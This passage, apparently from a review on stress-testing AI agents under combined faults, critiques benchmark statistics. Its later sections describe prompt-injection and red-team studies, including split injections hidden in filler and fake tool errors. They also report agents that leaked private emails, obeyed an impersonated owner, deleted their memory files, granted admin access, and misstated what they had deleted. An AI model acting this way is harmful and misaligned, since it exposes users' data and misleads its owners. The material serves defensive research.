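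The main experiment used three levels of rewording (0, 0.1 and 0.2), two levels of tool faults (0 and 0.2), two agent designs and two attempts, or episodes, at each task, for a total of 480 episodes per model. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now several generations old. He ran another 320 episodes to compare kinds of tool fault, which brought the total to 1,280.

Rewording clearly lowered success rates. Gemini's fell from 96.9% without rewording (155 of 160 episodes) to 88.1% at the highest level (141 of 160), a loss of 8.8 points with a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

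However, each group of 160 episodes mixes runs with and without tool faults, so the 96.9% isn't a clean score and the 88.1% doesn't measure the effect of rewording alone. The scores for the six separate combinations appear only in a plot, from which Gupta quotes 96.88% for clean runs and 84.0% for runs with both faults. Neither value is possible with 80 episodes per combination. The nearest possible rates are 96.25% and 97.5% for the clean runs and 83.75% for the others. Counting pairs of attempts doesn't produce the quoted values either. Without reliable scores for the four conditions, we can't apply any of the three rules for the expected combined effect. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, print the score for every combination in their arithmetic test.

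One comparison suggests that tool faults and reworded instructions may interact. Gupta reports that tool faults lowered the success rate of ReAct, the simpler agent design, by 7.5 points. Without rewording, ReAct failed in only 2 of 80 episodes, and 40 of those episodes had tool faults, so the faults could have lowered its success rate there by at most 2 in 40, or 5 points. If the 7.5 points is an average over all levels of rewording, tool faults must have done more harm when the instruction was also reworded. But this inference depends on a handful of episodes.

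Several of Gupta's general claims go further than the results:

| Claim | Results |
|---|---|
| Single-attempt success overstates reliability by 20–40% | In the four areas, it exceeded pass^2 by 0% to 17% |
| Tool faults do more harm than rewording | ReAct lost 7.5 points to each, and the other design, Reflexion, lost 10 to each |
| Simpler agents withstand stress better | With the most rewording, ReAct succeeded in 72 of 80 episodes and Reflexion in 69 |
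| Different tool faults partly cancel | Agents succeeded in 77 of 80 episodes with mixed faults and 75 with refusals alone |
| A 90% benchmark score means 70–80% in service | Gupta has no data from agents in service |

The claim about mixed faults also relies on a misleading comparison. Each tool call could receive only one fault, and the overall fault rate stayed about the same, so the mixture replaced some refusals with milder faults instead of adding faults to them. We would expect the mixture to score near the average of the separate tests, and it scored 96.25%, compared with an average of 96.7% for the three kinds of fault that Gupta tested alone.

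### How large an interaction the test could detect

Even with every score published, ReliabilityBench would be too small to detect most interactions. Under the additive rule, the interaction is

success with neither fault − success with rewording − success with tool faults + success with both.

With 80 episodes in each condition and success near 0.9, the estimated interaction has a standard error of √(4 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 80), or about 0.067, and a 95% margin of 1.96 times that, or about 13 points. A measured interaction of 10 points in either direction would therefore be consistent with no interaction.

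A true interaction would have to be about 19 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. For a 5-point interaction, the same chance would require about 1,130 episodes per condition, 14 times as many as Gupta ran. The surface is even less precise because it uses pass^2, which counts two attempts as one observation. That leaves 40 observations per condition and a margin of error of about 24 points.

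These calculations treat episodes as independent, although each condition repeats the same 20 tasks four times. If some tasks are harder than others, comparing each task with itself removes that variation and narrows the margin. If tasks respond very differently to the faults, 20 tasks are too few to represent other tasks, and the true margin is wider. Determining which applies would require the results for individual tasks.

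### Six faults and one robot arm

Comparing results task by task also reveals changes that averages hide. In the robot study from the opening section, Sawada and Kasahara gave each fault the same settings in the single and joint tests, so the camera shifted by the same angle whether that was the only fault or one of six. They tested six control models at three severities.

The table gives the number of starting situations, out of 400, whose outcome the single tests would not predict.

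| Model and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Net change in success (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 54 | 55 | +0.25 points (−6.0 to +6.5) |
| UniVLA, mild | 66 | 50 | −4.0 points (−10.0 to +2.3) |
| π0.5, medium | 81 | 53 | −7.0 points (−13.5 to −0.5) |
| VLA-JEPA, medium | 91 | 47 | −11.0 points (−19.5 to −2.8) |

For the first two models, more than a quarter of the outcomes changed, but the net change is compatible with zero. Testing each fault alone can also miss most of the failures. At mild severity, VLA-JEPA failed in 52 situations with all six faults present, but it had succeeded in 39 of them under each fault alone.

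Some of these changes could be due to chance. Three of the models, including π0.5 and VLA-JEPA, choose actions partly at random, so Sawada and Kasahara repeated all their tests with a new random seed. The rates of emergent failure and compensated success changed by less than 3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that the patterns are stable. But chance alone would also produce stable rates. A model that succeeded in 95% of attempts regardless of the input would show about 4% emergent failures and 25% compensated successes in each round, though in different situations. It would be better to check whether the same situations changed outcome in both rounds. OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA do not choose actions at random, so their results are stronger evidence that combining faults matters.

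The test design also makes compensated successes more likely, because each situation has six chances to fail under a single fault but only one under the combination. A test of two faults would probably find fewer compensated successes.

### Four hundred combinations for each question

Sawada and Kasahara tested only one combination of faults per situation and severity. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, tested 400 combinations on each of 1,500 questions about photographs. They degraded the photograph in five ways, such as blur and compression, and the question in five ways, such as typos and errors typical of scanned text, each at four strengths. They tested four open models on every pairing of the resulting 20 versions of the photograph and 20 versions of the question, and on each degraded version alone.

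In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the photograph was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained scanning errors. With both faults it answered "Brown".

| Model | Clean | One fault, average | Both faults, average | Both, if losses add | Questions that pass all single tests but fail some pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.3% | 40.0% | 38.6% | 38.7% | 61% |
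| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.1% | 67.9% | 66.6% | 66.7% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.5% | 69.4% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.6% | 74.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 26% |

The average scores show almost no interaction between the faults. For every model, the average loss when both the photograph and the question are damaged is within about 0.1 points of the sum of the two separate losses. The losses are so small that the multiplicative rule gives nearly the same predictions. But of the questions that the Qwen models answered correctly in every single-fault test, they got more than a quarter wrong under at least one combination of faults.

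Both results can hold because compensated successes offset the emergent failures. Questions that each fault alone would break also offset them, because the additive rule counts those questions twice.

The last column counts a question as affected if it failed any of its 400 combinations, so it does not measure how often a user would get a wrong answer. Among the questions that passed every single-fault test, the Qwen models failed only about 0.5% of the combinations. An affected question failed about 7 of its 400 combinations on average. Testing more combinations would probably raise the share of affected questions, even with the same model.

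The models always chose the most probable next word, so chance played a small part in the results. When Wan and Wang reran the two Qwen models' failures and comparable successes, about 90% of the failures recurred and fewer than 1% of the successes failed. They also reviewed 71 of the most doubtful failures by hand and confirmed 57 as real joint failures.

### What may change in a conversation

In these tests, the model or robot receives every fault whatever it does, but in a conversation, one fault can determine whether the agent encounters another. If a typo leads the agent to ask Davis for her order number again, it may choose a different lookup and never see the stale record. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of fault tests for agents, points out that two runs can have the same planted fault and the same outcome even though the agent had different information. For example, only one run may reach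 a later tool result that contradicts the fault. A tester therefore needs to record which faults the agent encountered as well as which ones were planted.

Agents also vary more from run to run. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) planted faults in the tools of agents running on six models and found that two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3% of the time. A tester who compared one run of each condition could therefore see more than a third of the outcomes differ because of this variation alone.

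In that experiment, agents treated an error reported by a tool as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but treated a plausible wrong value as a problem in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none. When both faults occur together, the visible error might therefore alert the agent to the wrong value and lead to a compensated success. The published figures cover the two kinds of fault separately, so they can't be used to check whether this happens.

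Wan and Wang never edited words containing digits, so we can learn little from their results about faults in order numbers or prices. Zheng and colleagues did combine faults in tool calls, but only within a single call, so an early fault could not change the agent's later steps.

### Covering every pair in nine runs

Running every combination quickly becomes too expensive. Four faults at three levels each give 3⁴, or 81, combinations. Software testers often use a covering array, a smaller set of tests that includes every pair of levels at least once. Nine runs are enough for Davis's return:

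| Run | Customer's words | Policy page | Earlier conversation | Order record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | Current | Complete | Current |
| 2 | Clean | Outdated | Shortened | Stale |
| 3 | Clean | Irrelevant | Wrong sum | Timeout |
| 4 | Few typos | Current | Shortened | Timeout |
| 5 | Few typos | Outdated | Wrong sum | Current |
| 6 | Few typos | Irrelevant | Complete | Stale |
| 7 | Many typos | Current | Wrong sum | Stale |
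| 8 | Many typos | Outdated | Complete | Timeout |
| 9 | Many typos | Irrelevant | Shortened | Current |

There are six ways to choose two columns, and each choice has nine pairs of levels, which makes 54 pairs. Each run contains six of them, so covering every pair takes at least nine runs, and this array needs only nine because no pair appears twice.

The savings grow with the number of inputs. In an example from Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 20 inputs with five levels each have about 95 trillion combinations, but as few as 45 tests cover all pairs. Testing only pairs is usually justified by how ordinary software fails. *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, a page from the US standards institute NIST based on thousands of software failures, reports that most failures involve one or two factors and progressively fewer involve three or more. Testers who want more assurance can cover every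 set of three or more levels. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) notes that covering sets of four to six has in some cases come close to testing everything.

The nine runs still cover only 36 of the 108 possible sets of three levels. For example, no run combines many typos, an outdated policy and a stale record. No run has faults in all four inputs, either.

The array may also miss a failure caused by a pair of faults it includes. Suppose many typos and an outdated policy together lead the agent to approve a forbidden refund. They appear together only in run 8, where the order record also times out. The agent may then hand Davis to a human before approving the refund, so the run passes.

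The array can't measure interactions on its own either. Every run except the clean one contains exactly three faults. If run 8 fails, we can't tell whether one, two or all three faults were responsible, because there are no runs with one or two faults to compare it with. Adding all eight single-fault runs and all 24 two-fault runs to the clean run would allow this comparison, but that makes 33 combinations instead of nine.

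Wan and Wang compared a covering array with other ways of choosing tests. They treated the kind and strength of damage in the photograph and in the question as four factors, so 25 combinations covered every pair. For questions that passed all the single tests but failed some combination, they measured how many each method found with 25 extra tests per question:

| How the tester chose 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
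|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | 80% | 80% |

A covering array spreads tests evenly over mild and severe damage, but the failures were concentrated in certain combinations, such as blur with neighbouring-key errors. Covering every pair of factor levels therefore does not necessarily find the most failures. This result does not refute the observation about ordinary software.

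Testing only the strongest damage also missed failures. For the Qwen models, between 11% and 14% of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength failed a milder one. The stronger versions were new random edits, so a mild version could damage an important word that the strong version left intact. Using the records from other models found the most failures, but this is worthwhile mainly for a tester who already has them, because collecting them from scratch took hundreds of thousands of model calls.

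### Predicting the combinations nobody ran

Another approach is to run all the tests with no more than two faults and predict the results of the rest. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tried this in *TESTIFAI* on four image tasks and one language task. In the language task, a model decides whether two questions have the same meaning, and the faults were synonyms, typos, contractions and changes in punctuation.

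With three faults, each absent or present at one of five strengths, there are 216 combinations. One has no fault, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three. TestifAI measures the 91 combinations with at most two faults and predicts the 125 with three. With four faults, it measures 171 of 1,296 combinations, so the share it measures falls from 42% to 13%.

The predictions come from a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree splits the measured results into small groups by the strength of each fault, for example all results with strong blur and moderate brightness. A tree's prediction for a new combination is the success rate of the group it falls into, and the forest averages the predictions of all its trees. This method can capture interactions between two faults because it does not require their losses to add or multiply.

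For broad groups of combinations, the predicted success rate was usually within 7 percentage points of the measured one. When all three faults were at strength three or above, the largest error was 10.9 points. Arif and colleagues also report that more than 90% of the errors for individual combinations were within 10 points, but the forest was trained on 91 of those 216 results. If all the larger errors were among the 125 new combinations, up to one in six predictions for those combinations could have been off by more than 10 points.

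The forest also can't predict a success rate below the lowest one measured, because its predictions are averages of measured results. Suppose that three faults at full strength leave success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 when applied alone, and that they act independently. The worst pair then has a success rate of 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, and all three together have 0.504. If 0.56 is the lowest measured rate, the forest can't predict 0.504. The method therefore probably overestimates success under the worst combinations, which are often the ones a tester cares about most. The published errors can't be used to check this, because Arif and colleagues define the error as the prediction minus the true value but describe positive errors as pessimistic, when a prediction above the true success rate is optimistic.

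They acknowledge that predictions can fail when three faults interact in a way that no pair reveals, and found that adding a few three-fault tests to the training data helped. But even perfect predictions would give only average success rates. In Wan and Wang's data, the additive rule already predicts the averages almost exactly, but it doesn't identify the questions that pass every single-fault test and fail a combination.

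### Whether different faults act by the same internal route

The effects of combined faults would be easier to predict if different faults disturbed a model in the same way. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind HIVE) examines whether this happens inside two open models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. The study used 500 multiple-choice questions and rewrote each in six ways, such as by rearranging sentences or adding irrelevant information, with only one fault per rewrite. When the models had answered the original question correctly, 8.1% of the rewrites made Qwen fail and 7.2% made Gemma fail.

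As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its internal state, and updates the list in each of its layers. Hu, Wang and colleagues tried to predict failures from three measurements:

- **Margin:** how far the score of the correct answer was above its nearest rival on the original question.
- **Displacement:** how far the rewrite had moved the internal state by a certain layer.
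- **Growth:** how much that difference grew over the next few layers.

The researchers tested the predictions on questions and a kind of rewrite not used in the fitting. Given one rewrite that caused a failure and one that did not, the combined score rated the first as riskier 95% of the time for Qwen and 91% for Gemma. Adding the kind of rewrite as an input did not make the predictor more accurate, so the warning signs were much the same for all six kinds.

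Much of this accuracy came from the margin, which alone reached 87% and 79%. On a second set of questions, the margin alone predicted Qwen's failures better than the combined score (96% against 93%). Some rewrites had changed the task. An AI-assisted check of 600 rewrites rejected every example of three of the six kinds, but the predictor worked about as well on the examples that passed.

Rewrites that produced similar warning signs did not necessarily push the model's internal state in the same direction. For 72 of Qwen's failures, the researchers moved the internal state halfway back towards its value for the original question, which corrected 51% of the answers. Moves of equal size in random directions corrected only 3%. In a later test, corrections computed from the same question repaired 16 of 37 failures, while corrections borrowed from other rewrites with the same answer letter succeeded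 in only 10 of 148 attempts. The failures also depended on the order of the answer options. Of 32 rewrites that caused a failure in at least one of four orders, 28 did so in only one order and none did so in all four.

Emergent failures could arise simply because the effects of faults on the margin add up, while the answer switches abruptly when the margin crosses zero. The margin is the logarithm of the odds of the correct answer against its rival, so this is the log-odds rule applied to one question. Suppose the margin starts at 3 and each of two faults lowers it by 2. Either fault alone leaves it at 1, and the model still answers correctly, but both together lower it to -1, and the model fails. If instead one fault lowers the margin by 4 and the other raises it by 2, the model fails under the first fault alone but succeeds under both, which is a compensated success.

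Hu, Wang and colleagues did not combine rewrites, so they did not test this explanation. *Latent Undertow* (2026) offers limited evidence that internal effects roughly add. Two typos about two tokens apart produced 1.6 times the internal signal of one, and typos further apart produced 1.8 to 2.0 times. But these figures measure the size of the internal change, and the model's answer also depends on the direction of that change.

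This account fits inputs that a model misreads. But an agent may read a stale order record correctly and be very confident in the wrong return. A large margin would not protect against that fault, so a predictor based on misspelt or reworded questions might rate the run as safe.

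## Hostile text among ordinary mistakes: the Agents of Chaos study

In most of the tests described so far, a researcher chose in advance which faults to combine. Someone who wants an agent to fail can also choose the faults, then reword the message and try again if the first attempt doesn't work.

### Average and worst case

Mei Davis was honest when her vague request and an old order record together led the agent to return the wrong bottle. A dishonest customer could use the same weakness to get two refunds for one bottle. Suppose that 5% of requests are vague, 4% of order records are old, and the two occur independently:

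| Request | Order record | Share of conversations | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the order | Current | 91.2% | 1% |
| Vague | Current | 4.8% | 2% |
| Names the order | Old | 3.8% | 2% |
| Vague | Old | 0.2% | 60% |

The average failure rate, weighted by each case's share of conversations, is 1.2%. A customer who always writes vaguely but can't tell when the record is old makes the agent fail in 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 60%, or 4.3%, of attempts. One who can also tell when the record is old makes it fail in 60% of attempts, and has a 94% chance of causing at least one failure in three independent attempts.

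The shop would see little sign of this in the average. If its engineers halve the failure rate in the first three rows, the average falls to 0.7%, but the attacker still succeeds 60% of the time. If they eliminate every failure in the last row instead, the average falls only to 1.1%.

Measurements of prompt injection show a similar gap. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to mislead agents through text from outside sources. Only 8,648, or 3.2%, succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. But participants misled all 13 models at least once. They could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker often can't.

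*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections for web-browsing agents, most of them from real websites. The injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when repeated word for word. A program then analyzed each failure, revised the injection and tried again, which raised the average success rate to 78.79% and the highest to 95.41%. Part of the increase comes from having more attempts, since an agent whose behavior varies from run to run may eventually fail even if the injection doesn't improve.

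The gain from adapting an attack can be much smaller. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an existing attack method broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and a method that adapted to the agent's responses broke 6 within 25 queries. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some defences that look strong against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones, although the 40 test cases came from a subset selected as vulnerable.

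### Two weeks with six agents

These tests include hostile text but few ordinary mistakes. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed both together. In February 2026 they invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks using six agents and trying to break them. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine and had memory files, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and permission to run system commands. It could edit any file in its workspace, including its standing instructions. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded.

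Every agent had an owner with authority over it, but other people could also message it. Some of their requests were friendly, such as asking one agent to teach another how to download research papers, but many were hostile. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools and messaging services. OpenClaw's security guidance advises against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't follow it.

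The resulting conversations contain both joint and chained faults, but nobody varied the faults under controlled conditions.

### A lost email

One conversation began when an ordinary technical error lost a researcher's email to Ash, an agent running on Kimi K2.5. The researcher complained on Discord, rejected Ash's solutions and accused it of violating privacy, and Ash apologised. The researcher then said that time was running out and asked for a list of all recent emails, supposedly to speed up the search. Ash supplied 124 records with senders and subject lines, mostly unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails.

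The lost message gave the request a plausible reason, and the accusation may have made Ash more willing to make amends. But the lost message was probably not necessary for this kind of attack, because a similar disclosure happened without any technical error. The same researcher approached Jarvis, another agent on the same model, with an invented project and an urgent deadline. Jarvis refused a direct request for a social security number but sent complete emails containing the number and bank details.

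### A false owner

Another attack exploited Ash's lack of memory across channels. Ash had refused a researcher's repeated requests for sensitive information about other users. The researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID did not belong to the owner, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not access the earlier conversation from the new channel, so it accepted the name as genuine and obeyed instructions to delete its memory files, change its own name and give the attacker administrative access.

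This comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the agent, the attacker and the false name stayed the same. Missing history is an ordinary fault, since every new channel starts without it, and it would usually be harmless with an honest user. The false name failed when the agent had the history but gave the attacker control when the history was missing, which makes this look like an emergent failure. However, the new channel was also private, and the researcher may have worded the requests differently, so the missing history may not be the whole explanation.

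Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one found this route. A success rate averaged over their attempts would have made the agent look fairly safe. An average would also have understated the risk when a researcher planted instructions in an outside document that Ash had agreed to treat as a set of rules. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the instructions after refusals, and Ash eventually complied in every case.

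### A real mistake and growing demands

In another conversation, Ash made the first mistake, having published a post that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained, as an honest person might, but then dismissed each remedy as inadequate and demanded a larger one. Ash removed the researchers' names from its memory files, offered to delete the main memory file but withdrew the offer, and then agreed to leave the server.

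Ash's confusion about its memory gave the attacker another reason to accuse it of dishonesty. Ash had said that the record was gone, but it had removed the names only from its stored files. They were still in the current conversation, which it continued to read, and a second researcher pointed out the contradiction. Ash had also promised to leave the server, which it couldn't do because only an administrator could remove it. These faults formed a chain, in which the post led to the complaint and Ash's inaccurate replies led to further demands. A single message from the owner ended the dispute, and Ash stayed on the server.

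An agent can also be suspicious of a message and still fail to check properly who its owner is. Two agents, Doug and Mira, received an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen. If the email had been true, they would have been asking the impostor, and the real owner would have had no way to convince them.

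### What the cases can establish

Shapira and colleagues say they aimed to show that attacks were possible in their setup, and one success per attack is enough to show this. They did not try to estimate failure rates, and their cases can't be used to calculate any because they didn't document every unsuccessful attempt and changed their approach in response to what the agents did.

The study also had no matched clean runs. To learn whether the lost email helped the attacker, a tester would need the usual four conditions, with the lost email and the pressure each present or absent. One conversation per condition would not be enough, because Doug and Mira ran on the same model and received the same request to move a file, yet Doug refused and Mira complied.

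### The same model in eight agent designs

Doug and Mira's different responses also raise the question of how much depends on the software and instructions around a model. In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this by running eight agent designs on one model, Qwen2.5-32B. They turned 91 questions from HotpotQA into research conversations and introduced 14 types of attack gradually over several turns.

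Agents of Chaos counted a security failure when the trace showed that the agent had used a tool without permission or unsafely, obeyed someone who lacked authority, or accepted hostile changes to its goals or memory. A wrong answer counted only if it could be attributed to the attack, which excluded ordinary mistakes.

The average break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph, which organises an agent's work as a fixed network of steps, to 51% for AutoGPT, which plans and repeats its own steps more freely. Attacks that ran up the agent's costs succeeded most often (62%), followed by attacks that confused it about who had authority (54%). The high rate for confused authority fits the cases in *Agents of Chaos*, though the agents and tasks were different.

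The designs differ in several ways, so comparing them can't identify which feature is responsible. Puppala and colleagues therefore removed individual features from two of the designs. Preventing the agent from saving to long-term memory reduced breaks from poisoned documents and manipulated plans by up to 35%. Removing retries substantially reduced the attacks on cost. But agents also use retries to recover from ordinary timeouts, so removing them may make an agent less reliable in normal use.

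Puppala and colleagues list all eight designs as failing in at least 30% of runs under direct prompt injection, but report an average below 20% for that type of attack. These figures cannot both be right, so the rates for individual attack types deserve less confidence than the general finding that designs differ. All of these tests used attacks without accidental faults.

### Injections combined with noise

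Researchers have mostly studied injections and noise separately. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) tested agents on mistaken tool calls and on hostile tool results, but in different experiments. Xu and colleagues leave combined noise to future work, and Zhou and colleagues do the same for injections in tool results. Experiments that combine injections with ordinary typos are hard to find. The closest evidence involves long irrelevant text and tool errors, but in both cases the attacker supplied the supposed noise.

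Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, tested agents that work with email, code repositories and workplace chat. They compared a complete hostile instruction with one split into incomplete parts, each with and without 8,000 tokens of filler. A search program optimised the attack separately for each condition. These are the average success rates for four models:

| Hostile instruction | Without filler | With filler |
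|---|---|---|
| Complete | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| In parts | 0% | 75.3% |

Filler made little difference to the complete instruction. Its average success rate fell by 4 points, which could easily be chance with 81 test cases per model, and the rate rose for one model and fell for the other three. But the split instruction, which never succeeded without filler, became the most successful attack with it. Starting from the complete instruction without filler, the additive rule predicts an impossible success rate of −4% for the combination, and the multiplicative and log-odds rules both predict zero, so the interaction is very large under all three.

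One possible explanation is that a model detects the attack when its parts are close together but not when they are far apart. The result overstates the effect for agents in general, because Lee and colleagues chose the four models on which their method had produced the largest gains. Across all seven models they tested, the split instruction with filler succeeded in 61.4% of cases, and the complete instruction without filler in 32.8%. For GPT-4.1, the two rates were almost equal.

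Long text that arrives by accident might have a different effect. *MINE* (2026) provides 694 pairs of short and long documents with injections for measuring the effect of length on its own. In each pair, the long version expands the short one to about 4,000 words.

Patel and Pai (2026), in *VATS*, placed a hostile instruction either in a successful tool result or in a fake error message. The attack succeeded on average 16.7% of the time in successful results and 50% of the time in error messages. They suggest that agents treat error messages as authoritative because they expect to have to fix something. That may be true, but the 50% comes from four models, each tested on one original error message, and two of them followed the instruction. Of the two that didn't, one had followed two of the three instructions in successful results.

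Patel and Pai then revised the error message and found a version that worked on all four models. They didn't revise the successful results in the same way, so this doesn't prove that errors work better for attacks. Two commercial coding agents, running on two of the same models, resisted the attacks completely. These agents could search the code in other ways, so the fake error didn't block their work. A real error might also make an agent more alert to a nearby hostile instruction, but this experiment can't show whether this happens because every error was part of the attack.

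Ordinary text before an injection may weaken it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), GPT-4o-mini followed an injection in 12 of 20 trials when it appeared in the first tool result, 4 of 20 in the second, 2 of 20 in the third and none in the fourth or fifth. The earlier tool results were correct, so the study did not test noise. Later injections also leave the agent fewer steps to act on them, and some agents may have finished before reaching the fourth or fifth result.

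A typo could change both whether the agent reads the hostile text and whether it obeys it. Suppose a typo in Davis's request raises the chance that the search returns a hostile page from 2% to 6%, but also makes the agent more careful, so that the chance it obeys the page falls from 50% to 40%. The attack's success rate rises from 1% to 2.4%. A test that always gives the agent the hostile page would show only the fall from 50% to 40%, so typos would wrongly appear to make the shop safer.

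## Searching for user behaviour that breaks an agent: TIPER

*Agents of Chaos* reports weaknesses that researchers found by trying one approach after another. A program can do the same with simulated customers, who need not be hostile. A customer who mentions one request at a time, or answers half of each question, may make an agent fail. But a program rewarded for every failure can also earn rewards by making the task impossible, for instance by having the simulated customer Mei Davis refuse to identify her order.

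*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search method called TIPER to avoid this problem. TIPER looks for a persona, a written description of how the simulated customer behaves, that lowers an agent's success rate while keeping the task solvable. AgentNoiseBench's noise generator also learned from an agent's failures, but it altered single messages, whereas a persona shapes the whole conversation.

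The personas usually combine several behaviours, so TIPER's results are evidence about faults that occur together in the user's messages. Because TIPER tests each persona only as a whole, the results can't show whether the behaviours interact.

### Simulated customers who spoil the task

An earlier benchmark, τ-Trait, gives each simulated customer one of four traits: scepticism, confusion, impatience or incoherence. Xie and colleagues audited 872 of its conversations and found that the simulated customer made an error that mattered to the task in 244 of them (28.0%). The rate ranged from 25.2% for confused customers to 31.2% for sceptical ones. Most often the customer contradicted the assigned goal, for instance by saying that only one item needed exchanging when the script listed two. Other customers broke the format of the conversation or stated facts that had no basis in the script.

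The 28.0% covers both successful and failed conversations, so it isn't the share of failures wrongly blamed on agents. Customers without a trait had no matching audit, so we also can't tell how many of the errors the traits caused. However, nobody had selected these personas for making agents fail, whereas a search that favours low scores would probably favour such errors too.

### The objective and the constraint

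Let p be a persona and p₀ the benchmark's default customer. For task i, Jᵢ(p) is the agent's expected score, counting only conversations in which the customer kept to the assigned goal and facts. The share of all conversations that meet this condition is ρ(p). TIPER's stated aim is to

maximise R(p) = (1/N) Σᵢ [Jᵢ(p₀) − Jᵢ(p)], subject to ρ(p) ≥ 1 − ε.

TIPER searches for the persona that most lowers the average score over N tasks, provided that the customer spoils at most a small share ε of the conversations.

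The search only approximates this. While it runs, its score counts every failure, including spoiled ones. A separate check, the integrity gate, then rejects a persona if more than 5% of the failed conversations contain a serious error by the customer. The gate can be much stricter than the formula. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations fail, and the customer spoiled 4 of them. With ε at 5%, the persona satisfies the formula because only 4% of all conversations are spoiled, but the gate rejects it because 40% of the failed conversations are spoiled.

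### One generation of the search

Xie and colleagues divided each benchmark's tasks into three separate sets for proposing personas, ranking them and running the final test. The telephone-support tasks were split into sets of 30, 30 and 54. The main search ran for 15 generations and kept up to three personas at a time. The steps below follow one generation, with invented results.

1. The search picks a current persona, here the default customer, and runs the agent against it twice on each of 10 tasks. The agent succeeds in 14 of the 20 conversations.
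2. A language model reads the traces and suggests three ways to make the customer harder to serve. It chooses one, a customer who mentions only one item at a time, and rewrites the persona.
3. Other programs check the text. The first draft tells the customer never to reveal an order number, so they reject it. In the second draft, the customer gives any known detail when asked directly, and it passes. The checks also reject near-copies of earlier personas and any that mention details of a particular task.
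4. The agent tries the same 10 tasks with the new customer and succeeds in 11 of 20 conversations. If it had succeeded in 14 or more, the model would have had to revise the persona, with up to eight attempts in total.
5. The agent tries the 30 ranking tasks twice each and fails in 24 of 60 conversations. Two judge models read the 24 failures and find one serious error by the customer. That is 4.2%, so the persona passes the gate. Two errors would have made 8.3%, and the search would have rejected it.
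6. The search compares the new persona with the ones it already holds, task by task.

Suppose it already holds the default persona and an impatient one, and that all three personas tie on 26 of the ranking tasks. The other four give these numbers of successes in two attempts:

| Ranking task | Default | Impatient | One item at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
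| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The new persona is at least as hard as the default on every task and harder on two, so the search drops the default. It keeps the impatient persona, which is harder than the new one on task 3. This rule, called Pareto selection, keeps personas that expose different weaknesses even if they are not especially hard on average.

After the last generation, the search selects the persona with the lowest average on the ranking tasks. The agent then attempts each held-out test task three times with that persona. The judges read every conversation, including the successful ones, and Xie and colleagues exclude spoiled ones from the score.

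### Lower scores on held-out tasks

Xie and colleagues first tested GPT-5.4 in 12 settings from four benchmarks, with GPT-5.4 also playing the customer. The scores are success rates, except in coding, where they are the share of program tests passed.

| Setting | Default customer | TIPER persona | Loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone support | 81.5% | 56.2% | 25.3 (12.3 to 38.9) |
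| Banking | 33.3% | 27.5% | 5.8 (−8.2 to 19.9) |
| Retail | 78.4% | 71.6% | 6.8 (−5.6 to 19.8) |
| Airline | 86.7% | 76.7% | 10.0 (−7.2 to 27.8) |
| Mathematics | 89.9% | 56.2% | 33.7 (21.1 to 46.1) |
| Database queries | 65.2% | 50.4% | 14.8 (4.3 to 25.5) |
| Tool calls | 52.6% | 40.0% | 12.6 (5.2 to 20.7) |
| Coding | 44.6% | 27.2% | 17.4 (7.0 to 28.6) |
| Delivery | 66.7% | 41.7% | 25.0 (15.0 to 35.0) |
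| In-store services | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10.0 (0.0 to 20.8) |
| Travel booking | 51.7% | 34.2% | 17.5 (6.7 to 28.3) |
| Several services | 54.2% | 34.2% | 20.0 (6.7 to 32.5) |

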